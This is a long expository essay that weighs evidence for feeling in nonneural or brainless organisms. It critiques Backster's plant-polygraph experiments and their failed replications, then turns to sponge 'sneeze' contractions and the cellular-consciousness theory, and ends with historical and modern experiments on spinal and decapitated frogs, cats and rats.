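In 1966 Cleve Backster ran a school in New York that taught police officers to use the polygraph, or lie detector. He had been an interrogation specialist for the CIA. On the morning of 2 February he watered a dracaena, a common houseplant, and wondered how long the water would take to reach the leaves, so he attached the polygraph's electrodes to a leaf. Moisture helps a leaf conduct electricity, so he expected the machine to show resistance falling when the water arrived.

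Backster described what happened next in Shift's *Exploring a Sentient World* (2006). The resistance seemed to rise at first. After about a minute, the line reminded him of the chart of a suspect who briefly fears being caught. He decided to threaten the plant as he might a suspect, and dipped a neighbouring leaf in hot coffee, but nothing noticeable happened. Almost 14 minutes into the recording, he thought of burning the leaf that held the electrodes, and the pen jumped to the top of the chart. He had not spoken or touched the plant, and he concluded that it had reacted to his intention.

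### What the polygraph measures

A polygraph records several bodily changes, including breathing and heart activity. Backster used only the part that measures the skin's electrical resistance, usually between electrodes on two fingers. This part contains a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit that balances the skin's resistance against known resistances. A small change in the skin's resistance unbalances the circuit and moves the pen.

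In people, the skin's electrical resistance falls when sweat glands become active, because sweat is salty water and conducts well. Galston and Slayman (1979) explain in *The Not-So-Secret Life of Plants* that the autonomic nervous system controls this sweating, which often accompanies lying and other emotional disturbances. Researchers today usually report skin conductance, which is 1 divided by resistance and rises as a person sweats.

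Measuring electrical resistance is useful in people because physiologists know how an emotion can cause sweating, which lowers the skin's resistance. But the reading doesn't show which emotion is responsible, and an honest suspect may sweat because the question is frightening.

A leaf has neither sweat glands nor autonomic nerves, but its electrical resistance can change for many other reasons. Most of the water that reaches a leaf evaporates through tiny pores called stomata, which open to let in carbon dioxide. Fabre points out in *La perception primaire des plantes* that stomata respond to light, heat, rain and wind, so small changes in a room's temperature, brightness or humidity might explain Backster's readings. Plants also produce electrical signals, such as those that make a Mimosa leaf fold. Poor contact between the electrode and the leaf can also change the readings.

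Water may even explain the famous jump. An upward movement of the pen on Backster's machine meant lower resistance, which he had expected when the moisture arrived. Fabre notes that by then Backster was no longer considering whether the water had reached the leaf. The jump was sudden, which perhaps fits a shifting electrode better than slowly rising water, but both explanations are more ordinary than mind reading.

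### Inferring an emotion from the shape of a line

Backster's first reason for suspecting an emotion was that part of the plant's trace looked like a human one. Galston and Slayman compare this to seeing a face in the full moon and deciding that a real man must be there. The plant's trace also contained unexplained wobbles, roughly once a second and twice a minute, and was much noisier than the human trace Backster published for comparison.

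Almost anything that is disturbed and then recovers will produce a line that rises and then falls back, including the temperature of a room after a door opens and closes. As evidence of fear in a leaf, such a curve probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Backster also attributed mental states to plants whose traces did not look like fear. He said that the downward trend after the coffee would indicate fatigue or boredom in a person. In an interview, Catalyst's *Plants Discovered Tuning to Us* (1971), he described a plant physiologist's visit to the laboratory, when five plants in a row gave a flat line and only the sixth responded. After learning that she roasted plants in an oven for her research, he suggested that the five had done something like fainting. When plants stopped reacting to repeated deaths of shrimp, he thought they might have adapted, which implied memory. Because he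 could match a mental state to a rising, falling, flat or fading line, no trace could have counted against the idea that the plants had feelings.

### The brine shrimp experiment

Backster knew he needed a better test than his own thoughts, since nobody can time the start of a thought precisely. In an experiment published in the *International Journal of Parapsychology* in 1968, he used the death of brine shrimp, small crustaceans fed to tropical fish. A machine tipped the shrimp into scalding water while polygraphs recorded three philodendron plants in separate rooms.

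The design included several sensible precautions. The machine killed the shrimp at a random moment, and everyone left the laboratory before each run. Some runs used salt water without shrimp. A fourth recorder was connected to a fixed electrical resistor instead of a leaf, to reveal faults in the instruments. Three people then marked the reactions on the charts without knowing when the shrimp had died.

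Backster carried out seven runs with shrimp, which gave 21 plant charts. He discarded eight, two because a pen had failed, three because the plant was too active and three because it was not active enough. He divided each remaining chart into six blocks of 25 seconds, and the shrimp died during one of them. The plants reacted in 11 of the 13 blocks with a death and in 8 of the 65 without one. He concluded that plants have a "primary perception", an unknown sense that lets them detect the death of other living things.

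According to Fabre, Backster's statistical argument was just that there were more reactions in blocks with a death (11) than in blocks without one (8). But there were five times as many blocks without a death, so he should have compared the rates, 85% and 12%, which make his result look stronger. If the numbers were reliable, they would be hard to dismiss as chance.

There are several reasons to doubt that they were. Backster said he had set the rules for discarding charts in advance, but a plant that does not react to a death counts against his hypothesis, so leaving it out raises the success rate. With the three inactive charts restored, the plants would have reacted to 11 of 16 deaths, or 69%, which is still high. A more serious problem is that the 13 charts came from only seven runs. The death occurred at the same moment for every plant in a run, so any disturbance that reached them all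 at that moment could have produced two or three apparent successes.

Backster hoped that using three plants would reveal electrical interference, which should produce similar changes on all the charts at once. But as Fabre observes, he also expected all three plants to react together when the shrimp died. His design therefore could not easily distinguish a reaction to the shrimp's death from interference.

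Backster also counted any sudden deviation within a block as a reaction. Galston and Slayman explain that known sensory responses are fairly constant in shape, size, duration and delay after the stimulus. Physiologists use this regularity to find weak signals in noise, by repeating the stimulus many times and averaging the recordings so that random fluctuations cancel out and a real response remains. Backster had too few trials to use this method.

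### Two attempts to repeat the result

In 1975, Kenneth Horowitz, Donald Lewis and Edgar Gasteiger of Cornell University published the best-known repetition of Backster's experiment in *Science*. They asked Backster for advice and kept the main features of his design, including the random timing and the separate rooms. They also put the plants in light-tight rooms, shielded them from electrical interference and filmed the shrimp being killed. In each run, three pipettes released shrimp into boiling water and two released only water.

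The Cornell team measured small changes in voltage across the leaf instead of changes in resistance. Galston and Slayman consider this better because it is more sensitive and picks up less outside noise. The team also set a numerical rule for what counted as a reaction. The largest change in the 25 seconds after a release had to exceed the largest change in the 25 seconds before it by at least 10 millionths of a volt. This happened in 10 of 60 recordings with shrimp and in 6 of 40 with water. None of the team's statistical tests linked the voltage changes to the deaths.

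A defender of Backster could object that a plant might react through its resistance rather than its voltage. To address this objection, the biologist John Kmetz returned to Backster's method. *Plant Primary Perception* (Kmetz, 1978) reports that he used the same type of electrodes and equipment from the same manufacturer. He ran the experiment in an empty building and brought in fresh plants just before each run. On Backster's recommendation, he used mating pairs of shrimp because they were likely to be in good condition.

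Kmetz recorded 42 plants, three at a time, while a machine dropped shrimp or sterile water into hot water every five minutes. The plants reacted in 14 of 252 recordings with shrimp and 12 of 252 with water. Chance alone would often produce a difference at least this large (p = 0.70).

| Experiment | Measurement | Reactions when shrimp died | Reactions in the comparison | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
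| Backster, 1968 | Resistance | 11 of 13 (85%) | 8 of 65 (12%) | 6.9 |
| Horowitz, Lewis and Gasteiger, 1975 | Voltage | 10 of 60 (17%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 1.1 |
| Kmetz, first series | Resistance | 14 of 252 (5.6%) | 12 of 252 (4.8%) | 1.2 |

When Backster heard the result, he told Kmetz that the recorder lacked a device for repositioning the pen. Kmetz replied that it had an automatic one, which the manufacturer considered reliable. He still ran a second series with 21 more plants, measuring voltage so that the pen device no longer mattered, and again found no difference between the plants' responses to shrimp and to water.

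Kmetz also looked for the source of Backster's pen movements. The electrodes pressed a salty gel against the leaf, and Kmetz found that the recording fluctuated just as much without the leaf. Water evaporating from the gel changed its salt concentration and therefore its resistance. The gel took 20 to 30 minutes to settle, and Galston and Slayman think Backster probably took most of his readings before then. The fixed resistor in Backster's 1968 experiment could not have revealed this fault because it was not connected through gel and electrodes.

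Drying gel explains why the pen moved, but not why it moved so often when shrimp died, since random fluctuations should have been spread over all the blocks. Nobody has established the cause of that pattern, which may have been some shared disturbance or chance in a small experiment. The larger experiments give little reason to think the plants perceived the deaths.

### Backster's reply

Backster did not accept the Cornell result. Psi Encyclopedia's *Cleve Backster*, a sympathetic account, quotes his objection that the team had kept the plants nearby for a week and washed their leaves before the test. He believed that this contact attuned a plant to the researcher, so that it no longer noticed something as subtle as a shrimp's death.

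An experimenter could test this objection on its own by washing half the plants, leaving the others untouched and seeing whether only the untouched ones reacted. Kmetz had already limited contact by bringing in his plants just before each run, and he still found no effect.

Backster's other explanations make the claim much harder to test. In *The Plants Respond*, a 1997 interview, he told Jensen that an attuned plant stays attuned to a person at any distance, and that planning an event in advance changes the outcome. "Repeatability and spontaneity do not go together," he said. In *Exploring a Sentient World* he added that a sceptical attitude could affect the results. Marcel Vogel, a researcher who supported him, said that experimenters needed spiritual development and empathy with their plants. Galston and Slayman call this a "no-lose proposition", because supporters can explain any failure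 by saying that the experimenter was not in tune.

But excusing failures in this way also weakens the successes as evidence. Suppose that a controlled experiment gives a positive result 5% of the time by chance. If plants do perceive death but planning and sceptics almost always suppress the effect, the experiment might still succeed only about 5% of the time. Neither a success nor a failure would then be evidence about whether primary perception exists. Backster's own experiment was also planned, automated and repeated over seven runs. He concluded in his 1968 paper that the plants' ability "can be independent of human involvement", which is difficult to reconcile with his later emphasis on the experimenter.

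Backster advised people to leave a plant connected, go about their work, keep notes and afterwards look for events that matched the pen's movements. He once poured boiling water down a sink, saw a large reaction from a plant and attributed it to the death of microbes in the drain. Jerry Solfvin, in a review of Backster's 2003 book *Primary Perception*, compares this method to shooting an arrow at a blank wall and drawing the target around it. So much happens in a building that almost any movement of the pen will coincide with something, and microbes die all the time, including when the pen is still.

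Some later researchers did report positive results. According to Psi Encyclopedia, a Stanford Research Institute project in 1975 recorded plants near people looking at emotional pictures, and found a significant correlation with the people's skin responses in 20% of cases. Such a correlation might have an ordinary cause. *Leveraging the Sensitivity of Plants with Deep Learning to Recognize Human Emotions*, a 2024 paper on using plants as sensors, notes that they respond electrically to light, pressure, temperature and electromagnetic fields. A nearby person who moves or breathes harder could change some of these. In a 1990 study, algae seemed to respond to the death of related cells when the experimenters were closely involved and knew the timing, but not when the procedure was automatic. This suggests that the experimenters were influencing either the cells or the scoring.

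### If the result had been real

Even a successful repetition would not have shown that plants have emotions. If leaves reliably changed their electrical resistance whenever shrimp died in another room, researchers would first conclude that something was reaching the leaves. It might be heat, vibration, an electrical pulse from the machinery or, much more surprisingly, a signal unknown to physics. They would need experiments to tell which. But detecting an event does not require feeling anything about it, as a smoke alarm shows when it detects a fire.

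The human skin response does not fill this gap, because a leaf could produce an identical trace through evaporation or a change in its pores. The causes must be alike, as in Hyslop's version of the argument from analogy, but Backster had shown only that the traces were alike. Galston and Slayman consider plants' lack of any plausible structure for perception or emotion a more decisive objection than any single flaw in his experiments.

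Backster's claims have also made it harder for other researchers to have their work judged fairly. *Plant cognition after Darwin*, a 2026 paper on the history of the field, describes how scientists became biased against studies of plant cognition after the publicity around *The Secret Life of Plants*, the 1973 bestseller that made Backster famous. But the failure of the shrimp experiment is not evidence against learning in Mimosa or peas. Researchers can test for learning in these plants without using a polygraph or assuming that plants read minds.

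## Sponges that contract without nerves

Sponges are animals, but like plants they have no nerves. They also lack true muscle, a mouth and a gut. An adult sponge stays in one place and filters food from the water it pumps through its body. Water enters through small surface pores called ostia and flows along branching canals to tiny chambers. Cells in the chambers drive the current with beating threads called flagella and catch passing bacteria. The water then leaves through a second set of canals and a chimney-like opening called the osculum. Flat cells cover the surface and line the canals.

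Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) write in *Cell consciousness* that all the standard theories of consciousness require neurons and a brain of some minimum complexity. If those theories are right, sponges can serve as a negative control, since anything a sponge does is something an animal can do without feeling. Sponges are also much more closely related to humans than plants are, and their cells contain many of the proteins that work in human nerves and muscles.

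### How a freshwater sponge clears its canals

Much of the evidence comes from *Ephydatia muelleri*, a freshwater sponge. Young ones are transparent and only a few millimetres across, so researchers can watch the canals through a microscope. Elliott and Leys (2007), in *Coordinated contractions effectively expel water*, disturbed them by shaking the dish or by adding ink, which clogged the chambers. Either disturbance set off the same sequence:

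1. The osculum and the outer surface contract.
2. The surface rises again, and the outflow canals widen, starting at the base of the osculum.
3. The smallest canals, near the edge of the sponge, widen too.
4. The ostia close, as many as 35 at once in one patch of surface.
5. The surface sinks and pushes water into the canals.
6. A wave of contraction moves along the outflow canals from the edge of the sponge to the osculum, squeezing the chambers on its way.
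7. A faster contraction runs up the osculum to its tip.
8. The canals and the osculum return to their resting size.

The cycle took about 19 minutes on average in 12 shaken sponges and 31 minutes in 8 sponges given ink. It is slow because the wave takes at least four minutes to cross a millimetre of the central canals. Up to three cycles followed a single disturbance, and in the sponges given ink, these cycles flushed out clumps of the ink. Undisturbed sponges also went through a full cycle about once every eight hours.

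Elliott and Leys also pricked sponges with pins, aimed jets of water at them and damaged their tissue, but this caused only local contractions, never the full cycle. If the full cycle were a sign of pain, we would expect injury to trigger it, so this result counts against that reading. It doesn't rule out every feeling, because a blocked nose is unpleasant without being an injury. But the cycle is clearly a response to clogging and rough water more than to harm in general.

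### The sensors at the outflow opening

Ludeman, Farrar and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary origins of sensation in metazoans*, found what are probably the sensors a sponge uses to detect a blockage before clearing it. In *Ephydatia*, every cell lining the inside of the osculum has two cilia, hair-like projections about 5 thousandths of a millimetre long. The cilia vibrate in the outgoing water but do not beat. Similar cilia in the human kidney detect the flow of fluid. Since all the water leaves through the osculum, a blockage anywhere in the canals could change the flow past the cilia.

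The team tested this idea by interfering with the cilia in *Ephydatia* and a related sponge, *Spongilla lacustris*, and then trying to set off the response.

| Species | Treatment | Number of sponges | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ephydatia* | Neomycin or the dye FM1-43, which block channels in cilia | 8 | Peak widening of the canals fell by 60% |
| *Ephydatia* | Gadolinium, which blocks the same channels | 3 | No response |
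| *Spongilla* | Neomycin for longer | 3 | No response |
| *Spongilla* | Verapamil, which blocks a different type of calcium channel | 5 | No change |
| *Spongilla* | Chloral hydrate, which removes cilia | 5 | No response until days later |
| *Spongilla* | Removal of the osculum | 3 | No response until it grew back |

Groups of three are small, and Ludeman and colleagues acknowledge that the drugs may have acted on more than the cilia. Chloral hydrate is particularly ambiguous because it abolished the response after 20 hours but took 70 hours to remove all the cilia, and doctors once used it as a sedative. Someone who thinks ether makes a plant unconscious might say that chloral hydrate put the sponge to sleep. But removing the osculum with forceps also abolished the response, and those sponges kept filtering water while they healed. The simplest explanation is that both treatments removed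 the sensors.

### How the signal spreads

Earlier biologists thought that each cell in a sponge might set off the next by tugging on it. Elliott and Leys found evidence for a chemical signal instead. Some cells crawl through the jelly-like layer between the canals without touching the canal walls. These cells stopped for about ten minutes as the wave of contraction passed, which suggests that a substance was spreading through the jelly.

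Ho, Goss and Leys worked out part of the chemical sequence in *ATP and glutamate coordinate contractions in the freshwater sponge Ephydatia muelleri* (2025). Researchers already knew that adding glutamate to the water sets off the full cycle. Ho and colleagues found that ATP, the molecule that cells use to store and transfer energy, widens the outflow canals. When they blocked the receptors for ATP, neither ATP nor glutamate had any effect in groups of five sponges, so ATP probably acts after glutamate. In their proposed sequence, the bending cilia let calcium into their cells, which leads nearby cells to release glutamate. The glutamate triggers the release of ATP, which widens the outflow canals. As the ATP breaks down, the glutamate signal takes over and narrows them again.

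Large doses of ATP made the canals widen so violently that some sponges tore their own surface. Sponges given the same dose together with an enzyme that breaks down ATP completed a normal cycle without tearing. The tearing, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of agony, came from a signal that the sponge could not switch off.

ATP and glutamate both carry signals between nerve cells, but that is weak evidence of anything brain-like in a sponge, since thale cress signals with glutamate too. *Amino acids integrate behaviors in nerveless placozoans*, a 2023 paper on another group of animals without nerves, lists dopamine, serotonin, caffeine and nicotine among the substances that make the marine sponge *Tethya wilhelma* contract. A chemical's role in people is a poor guide to its role in a sponge. GABA mostly quietens nerve cells in the adult human brain, but it sets off contractions in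 *Tethya* and prevents them in *Ephydatia*.

Some sponge cells look a little like nerve cells. *Profiling cellular diversity in sponges informs animal cell type and nervous system evolution* (2021) sorted the cells of a sponge into 18 types by which genes were active. One type, called "neuroid", releases substances from small packets and wraps its projections around the flagella of the feeding cells. This arrangement may allow communication within the feeding chambers. But most theories of consciousness require a network that combines information from the whole body, which is very different from a few cells signalling to their neighbours.

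### Contraction or relaxation

Researchers disagree about what the canal cells do when the signal arrives. Colgren and Nichols (2022), in *MRTF specifies a muscle-like contractile module in Porifera*, found that these cells in *Ephydatia* contain bundles of fibres with a type of myosin that many animals use in fast muscle. Myosin is the protein that powers muscles. Raising the calcium level inside the cells set off a full cycle. Sponges could no longer clear ink from their canals after a drug blocked the enzyme that activates the myosin. Colgren and Nichols conclude that the cells contract much as muscle does.

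Ruperti, Becher and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Molecular profiling of sponge deflation reveals an ancient relaxant-inflammatory response* that *Spongilla* deflates because its surface tissue relaxes rather than contracts. Three-dimensional imaging showed that the sponge lost about 40% of its volume as the inflow canals emptied. Its surface area stayed about the same, but should have shrunk if the surface cells were contracting. When the team cut the surface with a laser, the tissue sprang back, which showed that it is normally under tension. Nitric oxide, a gas that cells use as a signal, released this tension and made the sponge sag within five minutes.

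The same drug stopped *Ephydatia* from clearing ink and made *Spongilla* deflate. These results may be compatible. Colgren and Nichols also tried drugs that block myosin directly, and these produced something like the first half of the cycle but never the second, so perhaps relaxation starts the cycle and contraction finishes it. Even then, the two teams would still explain the first half differently, and they studied different species.

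### Electrical signals in glass sponges

*Ephydatia*, *Spongilla* and *Tethya* do not seem to use electrical signals to contract. Marine sponges still contract in water with enough potassium to block action potentials, and the contraction waves are too slow to be electrical.

Glass sponges, which build their skeletons from silica, differ from other sponges in that most of the body is a single continuous mass of living material with many nuclei, so no cell boundaries block electrical signals. *Physiology and Evolution of Voltage-Gated Calcium Channels in Early Diverging Animal Phyla*, a 2016 review, explains that sediment or a touch triggers a calcium-dependent action potential that spreads through this tissue. The flagella stop beating and the feeding current stops within about 20 seconds of the disturbance.

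This electrical signal is the closest thing to a nerve impulse in any sponge. Like the electrical signals of plants, it spreads through ordinary tissue instead of nerves. It switches off the sponge's pumps, which keeps the sponge from sucking in dirt. An electrical signal is thus no better evidence of feeling than a chemical one unless the body uses it for more than stopping the flow of water.

### The "sneeze" and the speeded-up film

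Biologists often call the movement a sneeze. Elliott describes it as "very like a slow sneeze" in *The contractile apparatus of a juvenile freshwater sponge, Ephydatia muelleri*, and he and Leys titled another conference abstract *Sponge Coughing*. Ruperti and colleagues prefer "deflation", partly because the term does not imply that any cell contracts.

The comparison with sneezing is strongest in a marine species. Kornder, Esser and colleagues (2022), in *Sponges sneeze mucus to shed particulate waste from their seawater inlet pores*, studied eight Caribbean tube sponges, *Aplysina archeri*. The sponges pushed mucus out of their ostia, against the incoming water, whereas biologists had assumed that sponges get rid of solid waste through the osculum. The mucus moved slowly over the surface, collecting particles and forming stringy clumps. Every three to eight hours, a wave of contraction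 lasting 20 to 50 minutes crossed the surface and shed the clumps into the sea. The team also filmed an undisturbed sponge on the reef doing the same.

The team measured the waste by standing sponges in bowls for a day. These bowls collected an average of about 51 milligrams of material, compared with 25 in bowls without sponges. How the mucus moves against the current is still unknown.

"Sneeze" is a fair name for what the sponge's movement achieves, since it expels mucus and dirt as a human sneeze does. But a human sneeze usually begins with a tickle in the nose, and a reader may imagine that the sponge feels one too. Jasper de Goeij, the senior researcher on the project, said in Earth.com's *Sponges "sneeze" to get rid of unwanted waste* that "sponges don't sneeze like humans do" and pointed out that a sponge's sneeze takes about half an hour.

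The sped-up film makes the contraction look more like a human sneeze. Kornder and colleagues took one picture a minute and played them back at 24 a second, 1,440 times faster than real time. At that speed, a contraction of 20 to 50 minutes lasts about one or two seconds, roughly as long as a sneeze. Someone watching the living sponge would probably not notice the contraction because it is so slow.

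Speeding up the film is good scientific practice because it reveals a co-ordinated movement otherwise too slow to see. But the film-maker chooses the playback speed, so the impression of a sudden, irritated jerk is not evidence about the sponge. Played at one frame a second, the same pictures would show a surface that gently tightens and loosens over 20 to 50 seconds.

### If the contraction did show feeling

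If a co-ordinated response to a disturbance were enough to show that a sponge feels something, the Venus flytrap would also qualify, as would slime moulds, whose separate cells use chemical signals to gather into a single body. Parts of the human body would qualify too. EMBL's *Ancient 'relaxant-inflammatory' response gets sponges moving*, the research institute's account of the work by Ruperti and colleagues, explains that the mechanism behind the sponge's deflation also regulates human blood vessels.

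The blood vessels matter because the argument from analogy depends on similar causes. The closest known human counterpart to the sponge's movement is the relaxation of a blood vessel, rather than a flinch or a sneeze, which both involve nerves. People mostly feel nothing as their blood vessels widen and narrow throughout the day, so the mechanism of the sponge's response gives no reason to think that it hurts or tickles. Sponges could still feel something, but other evidence would be needed to support that.

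### The claim that every cell is sentient

Baluška and Reber argue that every living cell is conscious, which would mean that sponges feel as well. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) call this theory the Cellular Basis of Consciousness. According to the theory, life and sentience began together, and even the simplest bacterium is aware of itself and has good and bad experiences.

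Reber and colleagues make two main arguments. The first is that bacteria remember, make decisions and co-operate, and that it is "simply inconceivable" that unfeeling mechanisms could produce such a range of abilities. The second is that if only animals with nervous systems are sentient, then a sentient species must have evolved from ancestors that felt nothing, and nobody has explained how neurons made this happen. They call this problem the "emergentist's dilemma", and avoid it by placing sentience at the start of life.

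Robinson and colleagues reply that the first argument rests on confusing feeling with sensing and processing information. A bacterium finds food by comparing a chemical's concentration now with its concentration a moment ago. A few molecular reactions, described by fairly simple equations, account for its whole "decision" about where to swim. Robinson and colleagues are right that this behaviour gives no reason to add a feeling to the explanation, and Reber and colleagues need such a reason. But Robinson and colleagues go too far when they say that these reactions leave no place for consciousness, since molecular reactions also underlie everything a human brain does.

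The second argument identifies a real gap, because nobody knows how brains produce experience, but the cellular theory has the same gap. Reber and colleagues admit that they must explain how the first living cell came to feel when the chemicals it formed from did not. They suspect that the cell's membrane and internal skeleton are jointly responsible. Baluška, Miller and Reber discuss these structures at length in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains* (2021). The theory lacks evidence that changing these structures changes what a cell experiences. Such evidence exists for brains. Robinson and colleagues note that electrically stimulating certain regions produces sensations, which patients can report.

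The 2025 paper *Neurobiological emergentism* answers the dilemma by treating sensing as an early ability that needs no nervous system and sentience as something that evolved later. This explains how a sponge could detect a blocked canal without feeling it, though not how sentience arose.

On the theory that every cell is sentient, a sponge feels even at rest, so its contraction would not be evidence of sentience. The theory also makes each of a sponge's many cells a separate conscious self, so it is unclear whose feeling the contraction would express.

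## Animals that react after losing the brain or its connection to the body

Unlike a sponge, a frog reacts to a pinch with the same kinds of nerve and muscle as a person. Its leg still withdraws after an experimenter cuts the spinal cord off from the brain. Physiologists call such an animal a spinal animal. A decerebrate animal has lost its upper brain, or the connection to it, but keeps the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Both react to injury in ways that look like pain, but most researchers assume that neither feels pain.

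### How a limb withdraws from harm

When someone steps on a tack, nerve endings in the skin respond to the damage with electrical impulses. These travel along sensory fibres that enter the spinal cord at the back. In the grey matter at the centre of the cord, the sensory fibres excite short connecting cells, which excite motor neurons. The fibres of the motor neurons leave the cord at the front and run to the leg muscles, where they release acetylcholine, a chemical that makes the muscles contract and lift the foot off the tack.

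The signal also crosses the spinal cord and straightens the other leg, which helps the person stay upright. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024) note in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* that animals still show this crossed response after surgeons cut the cord at chest level.

The foot can move before the person feels pain because the reflex takes a short route through the spinal cord. A painful shock at the ankle makes the thigh muscles contract after roughly a tenth of a second. To cause pain, the signal must also reach the brain and set off activity there. Fibres with an insulating sheath carry fast pain, while fibres without one carry slow, burning pain and take between half a second and two seconds to carry a signal the first metre. Pain that arrives after the foot has moved cannot have started the movement, though it may affect how long the person keeps the foot off the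 ground.

Nineteenth-century physiologists located this pathway by cutting it at different points in live frogs and then irritating the foot. The English biologist T. H. Huxley described the results in his 1870 talk *Has a Frog a Soul, and of What Nature Is That Soul*, which the table follows.

| What the experimenter cut or destroyed | Leg withdraws | Rest of the frog shows signs of pain |
|---|---|---|
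| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Main nerve of the leg | No | No |
| Root where the nerve enters the back of the cord | No | No |
| Root where the nerve leaves the front of the cord | No | Yes |
| Grey matter where the roots join the cord | No | No |
| Cord above the roots | Yes | No |

A frog with a severed front root showed signs of great pain but could not move its leg. When the experimenter instead cut the cord above the roots in another frog, the leg pulled away but the rest of the body did not react. Withdrawal and other signs of pain can therefore occur separately. If the front part of the body is the part that feels, judging by the leg alone would give the wrong answer about pain in both frogs.

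### The headless frog that wiped away acid

The British physiologist Marshall Hall believed that reflexes were purely mechanical. On a visit to Louisville, he cut off a frog's head in front of a group of doctors, and within a minute or two the body was completely still. Wible recalled in *A Letter on the Physiological Doctrines of Marshall Hall, M. D* (1853) that Hall asked whether the frog could stay so quiet after such an injury if it still had feeling and a will. The doctors agreed that it could not.

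In the same year the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on headless frogs. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, describes the most famous one. The experimenter touches the frog's thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid, and the frog wipes the acid away with a foot. The experimenter then washes the frog, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies the acid again. The frog typically uses its other foot, or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

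Pflüger saw this as a choice. The frog had lost its usual means of removing the acid and had found another, and he took such purposeful behaviour to be a sign of consciousness. He concluded that the spinal cord produces its own consciousness, separate from the brain's. He accepted that a kitten with a divided spinal cord therefore has two souls. The front half cries, runs and bites, and he maintained that the back half feels and wills just as much. *Anatomy and Physiology*, a nineteenth-century review, rejects a similar claim by the physiologist Volkmann on the grounds that, if every segment of the cord could feel and will, a human being would consist of as many individuals as there are pairs of spinal nerves (31).

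The philosopher Rudolf Lotze answered Pflüger almost at once. Otto Funke, who sided with Pflüger, summarised Lotze's argument in *On the Elementary Organization of the Brain*, an 1854 notice of work by Wagner. Lotze assumed that a mind cannot be divided, so cutting a frog in two could not produce a second mind. He explained the wiping as an after-effect of intelligence. In his view, the frog's mind had trained the spinal cord in useful movements before the cut, and the cord could still perform them mechanically. Funke objected that physiologists should not assume an indivisible mind before looking at the evidence.

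The idea of trained movements also didn't easily explain how headless frogs coped with situations they had probably never met. If an experimenter holds one leg at a right angle to the body and puts acid on it, the other leg slowly rises to the same odd position and wipes the acid off. Huxley described this as solving a problem that a frog's ordinary life could not have presented. But a mechanism that adjusts to its circumstances can handle a new case without training. Grau and colleagues describe layers of the spinal cord's grey matter that combine signals about the position and movement of the limbs. A circuit that receives such signals could direct one foot to wherever the other leg is.

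The English writer and physiologist G. H. Lewes, Pflüger's most capable ally, turned the argument into a dilemma. He challenged his opponents to name any behaviour that shows sensation and will, confident that he could find it in a headless frog. If he did, they would have to grant that the frog feels. If they denied that any behaviour shows feeling, they would have no reason to think that a healthy frog, or even another person, feels.

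Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, accepted that an intact frog could not act more purposefully than the injured one that wiped off acid, and concluded that purposeful action does not require consciousness. He also proposed that consciousness never causes movement, even in people. He compared it to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it.

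Huxley argued from human injuries that the spinal cord is not conscious. A man whose spinal cord is severed in the middle of the back feels no burn or cut to his feet, yet his legs draw up when someone tickles his soles. Serious injury to the front of the brain, however, abolishes consciousness. Huxley inferred that consciousness depends on the front of the brain in humans, and probably in other vertebrates, so a frog's severed cord is unlikely to feel anything.

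The man's report comes from his brain, which weakens the argument. It shows that he does not feel the burn, but a separate consciousness in his lower spinal cord could not influence what he says. Huxley admitted that no one could refute belief in such a consciousness by logic, and replied only that there was no evidence for it. Lewes added that a process may require an organ without taking place entirely in it. Breathing stops when an experimenter destroys the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, but it also requires lungs and blood.

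According to Klein, no experiment settled the dispute. The psychologist William James complained in 1890 that the two sides could argue forever, since one could keep extending consciousness down from the brain to the spinal cord and the other could keep extending mechanism up from the cord to the brain. By the end of the century most physiologists had sided with Huxley, largely because the search for mechanical reflexes was producing good research. In his 1911 laboratory textbook, Walter Cannon had students repeat Pflüger's experiment and told them that purposeful movements need not be intended. His only argument was a version of Lotze's.

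Klein concludes that the choice between the two views was closer to a convention than a discovery. That seems right about the arguments Huxley and Lewes used, but Lewes's dilemma only works if behaviour is the sole evidence. An intact frog has a brain related to the organ on which human feelings depend, and a headless frog doesn't. On the principle that like causes have like effects, this difference is also evidence about which frog feels. Someone can therefore think that the intact frog probably feels the acid and the headless one probably doesn't, even though both wipe it off. The headless frog's spinal cord could still be conscious, but the wiping is only weak evidence that it is.

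### Walking and learning without the brain

Spinal animals can do more than withdraw and wipe. Grau and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers held spinal cats over a moving treadmill. The cats' hind legs dragged at first, but after weeks of training they stepped in rhythm and adjusted to the belt's speed. The training probably reactivated a circuit already present in the cord.

The same touch can produce opposite movements in these cats. A touch on the top of the paw makes the leg bend more if it is swinging forward, but straighten if it is moving backward. When an obstacle appears repeatedly at the same point in the swing, the paw lifts higher each time, and it continues to do so for several steps after the researchers remove the obstacle. The nerves below the cut produce this whole change, though an observer might think the cat expects the obstacle.

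Rats can even learn to avoid a shock after their spinal cord is cut. In the experiments that *Metaplasticity and behavior* (2014) reviews, researchers cut the cord in the upper chest and began training the next day. In the apparatus that *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (2012) describes, the rat lies in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and a wire taped to one paw. Whenever the leg hangs low enough for the wire to touch a dish of salt water, it completes a circuit and a shock makes the leg bend. The shock stops as soon as the leg rises.

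Over a 30-minute session, the rats learn to hold the leg up for longer and so receive fewer shocks. A tense or overexcited muscle might also keep a leg raised, so the researchers pair each rat with a second one that receives a shock whenever the first does, regardless of its own leg's position. The second rat gets just as many shocks but does not learn to hold its leg up. The first rat's leg must therefore be responding to the connection between its position and the shock.

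The effects also last. *Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury* (2012) reports that trained rats relearn the response faster than untrained ones. Mason and Lavery add that a rat trained with one leg learns faster with the other. Rats that could not control the shocks have difficulty learning later, even when raising the leg would stop the shocks. This change takes place in the lower spinal cord, though people might call it giving up if they saw it in an intact animal.

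In all these experiments, the isolated cord adjusts a movement that the shock already produces. Mason and Lavery found no evidence that it can learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever, to gain a reward or avoid harm. If the cord feels nothing, learning to avoid harm by adjusting a reflex is weak evidence of pain in other animals, while learning an arbitrary action may be stronger evidence.

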